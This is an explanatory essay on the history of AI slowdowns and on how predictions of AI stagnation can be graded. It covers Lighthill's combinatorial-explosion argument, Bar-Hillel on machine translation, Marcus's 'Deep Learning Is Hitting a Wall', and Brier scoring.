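# What Distinguished Accurate Predictions of AI Stagnation from Failed Ones

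## When has AI slowed down, and what did people predict?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do what requires intelligence in people, such as understanding language, reasoning and learning. Work under that name began in the mid-1950s and has gone through repeated booms and slumps. An *AI winter* is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply, though technical progress may continue. Recorded use of the term dates back to a 1984 conference panel.

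People have predicted slumps in AI for nearly as long as the field has existed. A *stall prediction* is a public claim that AI or one of its methods will stop improving, lose its funding or fail to come into use. Some stall predictions are method-specific and concern a single approach, while others are field-wide and concern AI as a whole, regardless of method. The difference matters because the leading method has changed several times, and the field has sometimes kept advancing after one method stalled.

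### How the leading methods work

The first leading method was symbolic search. A programmer describes a problem as a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves, and the program tries sequences of moves until one of them reaches the goal. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw used this approach in the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Many people regard it as the first successful AI program, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council history of US government support for computing.

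Search is difficult because of *combinatorial explosion*, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. With 30 moves to choose from at every step, a program that looks ten steps ahead has 30<sup>10</sup> sequences to consider, or about 590 trillion. Newell and Simon cut the search down with heuristics, rules of thumb that save time but can miss the answer. Researchers at MIT instead limited their programs to small, simplified worlds. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971) answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks. But Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous demonstration dialogue and that the program never worked reliably even in this small world, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

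By the 1970s many researchers had concluded that a program needed knowledge more than clever reasoning. Expert systems applied this idea to narrow fields. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote if-then rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to the specialist to correct the rules that caused mistakes. Separate software, called the inference engine, chained the rules to reach a conclusion. Mycin, from Stanford, diagnosed blood infections this way. XCON, which started with 480 rules, turned customers' orders into computer configurations at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But expert systems were *brittle*, meaning they tended to fail abruptly on cases slightly outside those their builders had in mind. A small change in knowledge or practice could also make a whole system obsolete.

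Neural networks do without hand-written rules. A simple unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and gives +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is not. For two inputs the total is

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and training consists of comparing the output with the right answer, then nudging the weights so that the error shrinks. A single unit can only divide its inputs with a straight line. If each input is either +1 or −1, there are 16 possible functions of two inputs, and one unit can compute 14 of them, as Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, explain. The two it cannot compute are whether the inputs are the same and whether they differ.

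Networks with several layers of units escape this limit, but only if someone can train them. It is hard to tell how much a weight deep inside the network contributed to the final error. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. It needs units whose output changes smoothly, not ones that jump from −1 to +1. Paul Werbos developed the method for neural networks in 1971, but almost nobody noticed. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in the mid-1980s.

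Today's leading systems are also neural networks, but far larger. In *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Until about 2024, most improvement came from scale, meaning more weights, text and computation. Developers then relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained this way to work through a problem at length before answering. The claim that larger pretraining runs no longer yield worthwhile gains is therefore a method-specific prediction, which could be true even while the best systems keep improving by other means.

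### Slowdowns and recoveries

Histories of AI usually name four slowdowns, although historians dispute whether the third was a winter at all.

| Slowdown | Event that usually marks it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, from 1966 | A US advisory committee finds no near prospect of useful machine translation | New demand from the mid-1970s; statistical methods from about 1990 |
| Neural networks, from 1969 | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of simple networks | Backpropagation in the mid-1980s; deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, in the 2010s |
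| Britain and the elite US laboratories, mid-1970s | James Lighthill's critical report to a British research council (1973); stricter rules for US military research | Expert systems and new government programmes in the early 1980s |
| Expert systems, from 1987 | The market for specialised AI computers collapses | Deep learning in the 2010s |

At least five things can stall in AI: technical ability (what the best systems can do), research funding (most of it public for much of AI's history), private investment, products in use, and public attention. They have rarely moved together, but a table like this makes each episode look like one event.

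The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC (1966), advised the US agencies that had funded a decade of machine translation research. It found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". In one test on physics papers, readers of raw machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. According to *ALPAC*, a retrospective by Hutchins (1996), the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years. Interest had faded too. "The bloom is now off the rose," Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science*.

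Machine translation stayed in use after the research programme ended. The US Air Force installed a translation system called Systran in 1970, and the Commission of the European Communities did the same in 1976 (Hutchins, 2005, *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*). Canada had a working system for translating weather reports that same year. Troike (1976) noted that systems at two US government sites were producing thousands of usable scientific and technical translations a year, based on research nearly two decades old.

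Something similar happened to neural networks. After *Perceptrons*, research funding dwindled to almost nothing, according to a textbook cited in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts. Before the book appeared, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had already tried and failed to find a learning rule for networks with several adaptive layers, and had moved into signal processing. The single-layer rule worked very well there, and engineers at Bell Laboratories and elsewhere used it in high-speed modems and in devices that cancel echoes on long-distance calls. According to Widrow and Winter's *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition*, all high-speed modems used adaptive filters of this kind by 1988. Few people would have called a modem AI, even though these filters share their core component, the weighted sum, with the early networks.

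In the 1970s some institutions cut back on AI while others kept supporting it. After Lighthill's report, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. In the United States, funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford from DARPA, the military's research agency, did not "diminish much", according to the National Research Council, but DARPA demanded interim reports and tangible results. Meanwhile the main US association of AI enthusiasts grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, according to Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. Speech recognition shows how long research can take to become a product. DARPA spent $3 million a year on it for five years, then declined to fund a second phase, in part because some of its managers thought the programme had failed. IBM kept investing. The dictation software that Dragon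 Systems launched in 1997 drew directly on work from the DARPA programme.

The expert-system bust looks most like a general collapse, and private funding fell the most. The AI industry had grown from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Then cheaper general-purpose workstations undercut the machines that companies had built to run Lisp, the main AI programming language. *Deployment economics*, meaning whether a working system earns or saves more than it costs to build, run and maintain, turned out badly for many buyers. By 1989 even DEC, the showcase customer, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Public attention declined for two decades, and by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

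Federal research funding rose at first, from $257 million in 1987 to $274 million in 1988, although it fell from $165 million to $159 million outside DARPA's Strategic Computing Program, a large push towards military applications. More than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were still in use, according to one estimate from 1997. US patents related to AI rose from roughly 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because the rules on patenting algorithms had loosened. Much of the technology had become part of larger software, where customers did not see it.

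### What people expected

The best-known forecasts from AI's early decades are optimistic. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years. I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, guessed in 1962 that machines would be taking over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine cleverer than any human to about 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

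But doubt about rapid progress was already a respectable position within AI before the Lighthill report appeared. Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found that later writers had often exaggerated the hype. In 1970, for instance, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 percent expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent expected them to take more than 50 years.

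The doubters made very different claims. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive because Taube never seems to explain why the human brain should escape the same limit. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report for the think tank RAND. Muehlhauser judged these criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

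In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. In the same article, he expected little that was spectacular from attempts to imitate the brain's neurons "within the next decade or two", barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The second forecast holds up well, since neural networks did not return to favour until the mid-1980s, about when his forecast period ended. The breakthrough came in mathematics, not neurophysiology.

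ALPAC limited its judgment to the near future. Victor Yngve, who led machine translation research at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers could gain the necessary knowledge. The committee printed his view and still advised against funding research in the hope of better practical translation. Elaine Rich's 1983 AI textbook, by contrast, dismissed learning in random networks in two sentences because no such attempt had met with any success. This was a harsh but defensible description of past work, but a very badly timed guide to the next few years.

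The forecasters had much the same evidence. They could examine the programs, researchers widely knew about the failures, and optimists and sceptics often argued from the same demonstrations. What did the accurate forecasters do differently?

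## When does a prediction of stagnation count as correct?

Many predictions of AI stagnation are worded so loosely that both the forecaster and the critics can claim the outcome proved them right. A prediction can be graded only if it specifies what will stall, how widely, by when, why, and with what confidence.

Shannon's 1963 forecast about imitating neurons does well by this standard. It concerned research results from a single method, set a time limit, and made an exception for a breakthrough in neurophysiology, which shows roughly where he thought the obstacle lay. It lacks only a stated level of confidence. The prediction "An AI winter is coming" specifies none of the five. In 1988 the market for Lisp machines was collapsing while federal research funding rose, so a grader could mark that prediction right or wrong just by choosing what to count.

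When a prediction's wording is ambiguous, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) advises graders to use the most reasonable version that could turn out false, without making claims they like more modest or claims they dislike more extreme. The cause a forecast gives for stagnation should be graded separately from its outcome. As the programmer Dan Luu points out in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, people can be right for bad reasons or have sensible reasons for a forecast that fails.

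### Dates, defaults and memory

A prediction with no date can never be proved wrong. In November 2024 Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue then rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, but, as Luu notes, a defender could still say that the company hasn't died yet. Luu also says that sceptics, like enthusiasts, have a habit of replacing a failed prediction with a similar one set at a later date, so only someone who kept the earlier versions can see how many have failed.

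The argument that AI progress must level off because no exponential lasts for ever has the same weakness. According to Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts the premise but objects that the argument is empty unless the speaker can say when progress will level off. One of his comparisons is with official forecasts of solar power, which were too low year after year.

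A forecast with a deadline is marked wrong if the event happens late. The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends each issue with about ten forecasts, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline roughly a year away. Its writers never edit the wording, and they grade the results themselves in the next issue. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. A year later they marked this a miss, though it has since come true. Of the 69 forecasts they have graded, they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and they tell readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

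Claims of the form "not before year X" have the opposite problem. A prediction that no machine will do a certain job before 2060 looks correct until somebody builds the machine. If it has held up by 2030, it still has thirty years to run. Yearly scorecards, like those the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) publishes for his own dated forecasts, are fair only if they leave such claims open until their deadlines. A near deadline can also make a claim too easy to get right, if hardly anyone expected the event by then. The State of AI Report team noted that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative.

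Graders should rely only on what a forecaster wrote at the time, not on anyone's memory of it. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This is *hindsight bias*, which Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event. They count more than 800 papers on it. A forecaster who predicted a stall may remember a sharper warning than the one on the page, and an opponent may remember a sillier one.

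### Scoring confidence

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a way to grade forecasts that come with probabilities in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The version in common use, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

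Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. (Brier's original formula counted "happens" and "does not happen" separately, which doubles the numbers.)

Suppose two people forecast whether AI will stall within five years. One puts the chance at 80 percent, the other at 20 percent, and AI does not stall. The first scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and the second (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If AI had stalled, the scores would have been reversed. Anyone who says 50 percent scores 0.25 in either case.

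Squaring punishes confident mistakes, and it also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating for effect therefore makes the expected score worse.

A single score is weak evidence, because someone who is right to say 80 percent will still be wrong one time in five. Scores on different sets of questions are not comparable either, since some questions are easier than others. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, recommends a skill score instead:

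skill = 1 − B / B<sub>ref</sub>

B<sub>ref</sub> is the score of a simple reference forecast, which can come from the *base rate* (how often that kind of event has happened) or from assuming that things will stay as they are. Comparing forecasters with this reference avoids giving them credit for easy predictions that something won't happen before year X. If an event happens in one year out of ten, a forecaster who gives it a 10 percent chance every January will have a Brier score of 0.09 over a typical decade, which looks excellent. But anyone who knew only the base rate would have scored the same, so the forecaster's skill is zero.

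### Grading "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Few predictions of an AI stall come with a probability. The most disputed one of recent years, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 10 March 2022), gives neither a probability nor a date for the stall.

Marcus disputed the belief that language models would keep improving as long as developers added data and computation. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had found that models predicted text better as they grew, and that the improvement followed regular curves, known as scaling laws. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that the laws were only observations that might stop holding. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited research at DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than OpenAI's GPT-3, in which scaling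 had begun to falter on measures of toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit, rule-based processing found in ordinary software and early AI. He pointed to a recent contest in which a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep-learning entries by three to one at NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time.

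Marcus named a method and a cause, but he gave no deadline, unless "already" counts as one. His confidence is also unclear, because he wrote "perhaps" but the title omits it. "Perhaps" might mean 30 percent or 60 percent. If no stall occurred, a 30 percent forecast would get a Brier score of 0.09 and a 60 percent forecast would get 0.36.

A month later OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator. OpenAI's Greg Brockman posted a picture he had made with the prompt "deep learning hitting a wall", and Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Marcus quotes both jibes in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*.

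He has defended the essay ever since. In March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he went through it almost line by line, marked most lines "still true", and concluded that the article was "right on the money", though he would slightly soften the title. But many of those lines described AI in 2022 and were not forecasts. One was that few fields have been so full of hype, which was unlikely to turn out false. In February 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he conceded that he had written the essay "too soon" and had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's report-writing tool, might work.

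The grade depends on which prediction a reader takes from the essay.

| Reading | What would refute it | Grade in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models stop improving | A larger model that is clearly better | Wrong |
| Reliability stays poor | Models that people can trust with high-stakes work unchecked | Right that errors persist, wrong that progress on them was stalling |
| Deep learning alone will not suffice | A general, trustworthy system made of neural networks alone | Open |
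| Hybrid methods will be needed | Leading systems that do without symbolic parts | Right in a loose sense |

Anybody who saw only the title would naturally choose the first reading, and it failed within months. By August 2022 OpenAI was demonstrating GPT-4 to Bill Gates, and Marcus himself later called GPT-4 "one more huge advance". He has a better case from late 2024. In December of that year the programmer Simon Willison, summarising an essay by Arvind Narayanan and two colleagues, wrote that no laboratory had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. The dominant view by then was that scaling up models was finished and that gains would come from giving them more computation while they answer. But someone who said "already" in March 2022 can't take much credit for a slowdown that began after GPT-4. The best systems also kept improving. *November Inflection* (2026), a post on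 Martin Fowler's software site, describes the arrival of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as a key moment for AI-assisted programming. Its writer, who had been programming for almost four decades, stopped writing code by hand at about that time.

One of Marcus's examples of unreliability was a story in which a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Alexander, 2022) reviewed Marcus's published lists of such failures and found that later models soon handled most of them correctly. Marcus conceded that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (Todd, 2025) added that reasoning models do much better on such tasks because they can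 check their own work.

Marcus answers that the examples change but the problem remains. In 2025 he noted that many of the numbers in a much-praised Deep Research paper on tariffs were apparently made up. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he still blamed unreliability for businesses' poor returns from AI, while granting that there is "an argument that things are improving". If he predicted only that models would keep making stupid mistakes, he has been right for more than four years. But he never named an error rate, so any mistake confirms the claim. His 2022 evidence was also about a trend, which did not stall. Even his 2024 review recorded progress on toxic language.

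Marcus himself prefers the reading that deep learning alone will not suffice. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In a post on X, Marcus (2026) wrote that the essay was never about "AI's potential upper limits" and that its substance was "100% correct". His earlier writing supports this reading. In the Nautilus essay he wrote that deep learning would prove "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs, and in June 2022, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answered his own question with "Probably so."

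But Marcus has since narrowed his claim. In 2022 he doubted deep learning, and by 2025 he was describing the key claim as one about the "pure scaling of LLMs" (large language models). Scaling was part of the original argument, and in Fortune (2025) he singled out a passage on the holes in the scaling case as central. He was right about pure scaling, because reasoning models took more than larger pretraining runs. But these models are still neural networks, so their success doesn't show that deep learning is insufficient. That broader claim has no deadline, so nobody can refute it until someone builds AGI out of neural networks alone.

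His strongest example of a hybrid is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After its source code leaked, he reported in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that its central component was 3,167 lines long and consisted largely of nested if-then rules with 486 branch points. He also counts code interpreters, which let a language model run programs, and the rule-based checks that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. He was already using this broad definition in 2022, when he classed AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a hybrid because it pairs neural networks with a search through possible moves.

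Almost any AI system qualifies as a hybrid. Marcus wrote in the same essay that virtually all software manipulates symbols, and every neural network runs inside software. The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that earlier "walls" had turned out to be temporary hurdles, and that networks might learn to handle symbols. Marcus replied in his Noema essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that a network which learns to manipulate symbols is still a hybrid. On that definition, a system trained by deep learning alone could prove him right about hybrids while proving him wrong about deep learning.

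Asking which part of a system produced the gains would be more informative. Marcus says that "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling" but because it is a hybrid. But Anthropic had launched Claude Code months before November 2025, and programmers noticed the jump when a new model arrived. The rules around the model surely help, but they probably don't explain most of an improvement that came with a new model.

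Marcus scores better when his claims are graded one at a time than when only his headline is graded. Dave Goldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, used Claude and ChatGPT to score 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter, which began two months after the Nautilus essay. Marcus did best when he was specific and technical. No human verified the verdicts, and in a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, Goldblatt conceded that it is circular to have language models judge claims about language models. One commenter there raised a problem that better graders would not solve, which is that a tally like this gives full credit to every true remark about a model's mistakes, even when Marcus used the remark to support a larger prediction that failed.

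## Did it help to name a technical obstacle?

Marcus's specific, technical claims held up better than his headline, which suggests that forecasters do better when they name the mechanism behind a stall. Three older predictions test this well because each named a real weakness and enough time has passed to see how long it lasted. The weaknesses were combinatorial explosion in search, lack of world knowledge in machine translation, and brittleness in expert systems.

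### Combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI. The Science Research Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from the AI laboratory in Edinburgh and asked him for an outsider's view. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. The council published his survey with four responses as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

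Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that take over particular jobs, such as reading print, translating or proving theorems.
- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system:** programs that model how brains and minds work.
- **B, the bridge between them:** "building robots", by which he meant any program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job. Chess programs and SHRDLU, the program that talked about coloured blocks, both fell under this heading.

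He thought that automation and brain modelling had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. But he thought the work meant to connect them was failing, and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, researchers' failure to recognise the implications of combinatorial explosion. A general-purpose program knows too little about any particular problem to narrow down the combinations it tries. The builders of the programs that worked had put in detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject. One such program was Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Lighthill concluded that the intelligence in these programs was human, and that widening the subject would bring the explosion back. SHRDLU needed a large computer just to hold a slow conversation about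 a table of blocks, and he wrote that extending its methods much further would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

Chess shows how fast the numbers grow. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks ten half-moves ahead (five moves by each side) faces

35<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup>

lines of play. At a million positions a second, examining them all would take 87 years.

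Alpha-beta pruning finds the same best move with far less work. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If the first reply it tries for the opponent wins a piece, it can drop the second move without checking the other 34 replies, because that move is already worse than the first. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. With the worst ordering it saves nothing. With the best, if there are w moves in each position and the program looks d half-moves ahead, the number of final positions it must examine falls to

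w<sup>⌈d/2⌉</sup> + w<sup>⌊d/2⌋</sup> − 1

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. Pruning therefore roughly halves the exponent. For ten half-moves the work is on the order of 35<sup>5</sup>, or 53 million positions. (The exact minimum is twice that, about 105 million.) The 87 years shrink to less than two minutes, and good programs later came within 50 percent of the minimum.

But even with the exponent halved, the search still grows exponentially. A computer a thousand times faster can search only about two half-moves further without pruning, and about four with perfect pruning. Lighthill made the same complaint about theorem-proving programs, where exponential growth quickly cancelled out any gain in computer power.

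Lighthill reported that the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs in English county clubs and that masters beat them easily. Their modest success came mainly from the evaluation function, a formula written by people that scores a position, while the computer contributed speed in looking a few moves ahead. He did not predict when, or whether, a computer would become chess champion, but he used these findings as evidence for a broader claim that had a date. He wrote that people who had studied such programs generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems that could learn, or organise themselves, on a large base of knowledge "in the 20th century", and he clearly agreed. Some of the scientists who wrote to him thought that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s.

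#### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, called the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against basic AI research. He replied that researchers had known about it for years and had developed heuristics because of it. He said "one simply cannot know at this stage" whether heuristics would be enough for very large bodies of knowledge. He also conceded that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics.

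John McCarthy of Stanford, the inventor of Lisp, made the same point in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, writing that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the start. He also corrected Lighthill on chess. Experiments had shown that choosing which lines to examine mattered even more than the evaluation function, because programs usually went wrong by overlooking a line rather than by misjudging a final position. McCarthy had bet £250 that programs would play better than amateurs by 1978. He expected that master-level chess would require programs to recognise patterns of play as well as search better, but he declined to name a date for this.

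Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, mostly attacked the method of Lighthill's survey. Lighthill had read the work of the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions. Michie listed alpha-beta pruning and theorems about heuristic search among the field's achievements, but he did not explain how they would overcome the combinatorial explosion.

None of these replies showed that Lighthill was wrong. Researchers can know about an obstacle for twenty years without finding a way round it. Complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are, soon made his case look stronger. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that AI researchers who applied it found that their key problems were NP-complete or harder. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem without the work growing explosively as the problem gets larger. But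 this concerns the hardest cases, so programs may still solve most of the cases people care about, or find a good answer when the best one is out of reach.

#### What happened

McCarthy lost his bet in 1978, when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program of the day by 3½ points to 1½. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second, so the 105 million positions in the example above would have taken it about half a second. The combinatorial explosion remained, but special chips and pruning let Deep Blue search far enough ahead to win. It reached championship level mainly through deeper search, which also disproved McCarthy's own forecast.

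Go has around 250 moves in a typical position, too many for faster search alone to handle. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth examining and to evaluate the resulting positions. A year later, its successor AlphaZero learned chess purely by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Lighthill had noted that nobody considered learning programs applicable to chess "at present". AlphaZero had in effect created its own heuristics, a problem Sutherland had written 45 years earlier had no solution in sight.

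Lighthill correctly predicted that nobody would build a general system that learned from a large body of knowledge before 2000. Nobody did so for about another twenty years, until large language models appeared. He did much better than his correspondents who hoped for an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s. But he was wrong about how much the combinatorial explosion would limit narrower tasks. He thought that programs could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and that reading handwriting was "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s people could dictate to their computers, and banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

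In both cases, researchers got around the obstacle by building programs that learn from examples. Training finds good weights for a neural network without trying every possible set. The combinatorial explosion Lighthill described still affects any program that tries every combination, but the leading methods no longer work that way.

### World knowledge in translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, started working on machine translation at MIT in 1951. He later thought that in 1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that by the end of 1958 the worldwide effort had reached the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and $3 million a year. Many of these workers were aiming for fully automatic translation as good as a qualified human's, and he told them to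 give up that goal.

Bar-Hillel's argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure for small children. Any reader immediately chooses the enclosure, but he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

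Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know the usual sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens, and so know that the box would only fit in a playpen. Grammar and the neighbouring words are not enough to settle it. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had launched much of the research, had suggested that a program could always work out an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers because they also use their own knowledge, which a computer doesn't have.

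Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why nobody could simply give the machine the knowledge. He called the idea "utterly chimerical" because it would require a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

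Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by the share of the problem already solved. Suppose each word in a twenty-word Russian sentence has two possible English renderings on average. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, the number of possible versions falls from tens of thousands to 3<sup>4</sup> = 81, and the job looks nearly finished. He expected the remaining ambiguities to take many times more effort than all the earlier ones, and a few percent to be impossible to resolve with any amount of effort.

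#### How far the prediction held

In the appendix, Bar-Hillel ruled out fully automatic high-quality translation "in the foreseeable future", but in the main survey he made the stronger claim that he had almost proved it unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". The weaker claim held up very well. Erwin Reifler, who led the translation group in Seattle, had said in 1957 that the remaining linguistic problems would soon be solved for several important languages, but rule-based programs never solved them. Bar-Hillel's advice to have machines produce drafts for human editors was also good, since for decades anyone who needed accurate results had to use them that way.

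The second claim was wrong. Statistical programs began learning from collections of human translations around 1990, and neural networks began replacing them in the leading commercial services in 2016. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, is a good test of Bar-Hillel's argument. Its sentences contain pronouns that a reader can interpret only with everyday knowledge, such as which of two objects is too big to fit inside the other. Language models were getting about 90 percent of them right by 2019, nearly sixty years after Bar-Hillel described the obstacle, and current models interpret the box and pen example correctly.

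Bar-Hillel was right that a single paragraph does not contain the knowledge needed to interpret it, but programs can learn much of that knowledge by training to predict the enormous amount of other text people have written. These programs learn a good deal about the sizes of boxes and pens without anyone having written the universal encyclopedia by hand.

Bar-Hillel had come close to this answer seven years earlier, when he wrote in *Machine Translation* (1953) that accurate automatic translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programming techniques that let machines learn, or some combination of the two. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights of 16 bits each, takes up 2.8 trillion bits. In 1960 he still wrote that machines would never translate consistently well unless they could learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". But he left this exception out of his proof, and in the same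 survey he warned researchers against overrating statistics. He was mainly criticizing word-frequency counts, which was fair at the time, but his warning steered readers away from the family of methods that eventually worked.

One of his lesser-known warnings has held up better than the proof. He feared that programs that chose the most likely rendering would produce smooth, grammatical text with mistakes readers could not detect, which he considered worse than clumsy output. Fluent errors are still a problem in neural network systems.

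### Brittleness in expert systems

By 1984 companies were rushing to buy expert systems. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually did not detect when a problem exceeded their limits.

His main example was Mycin, a program that advised doctors on infections. He did not dispute that it worked well. When used as intended, it scored better than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. But Mycin could represent only bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, not doctors, hospitals, illnesses or death. Researchers identified the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease after Mycin was finished, and the program could respond to the name only with a message that it was unrecognised.

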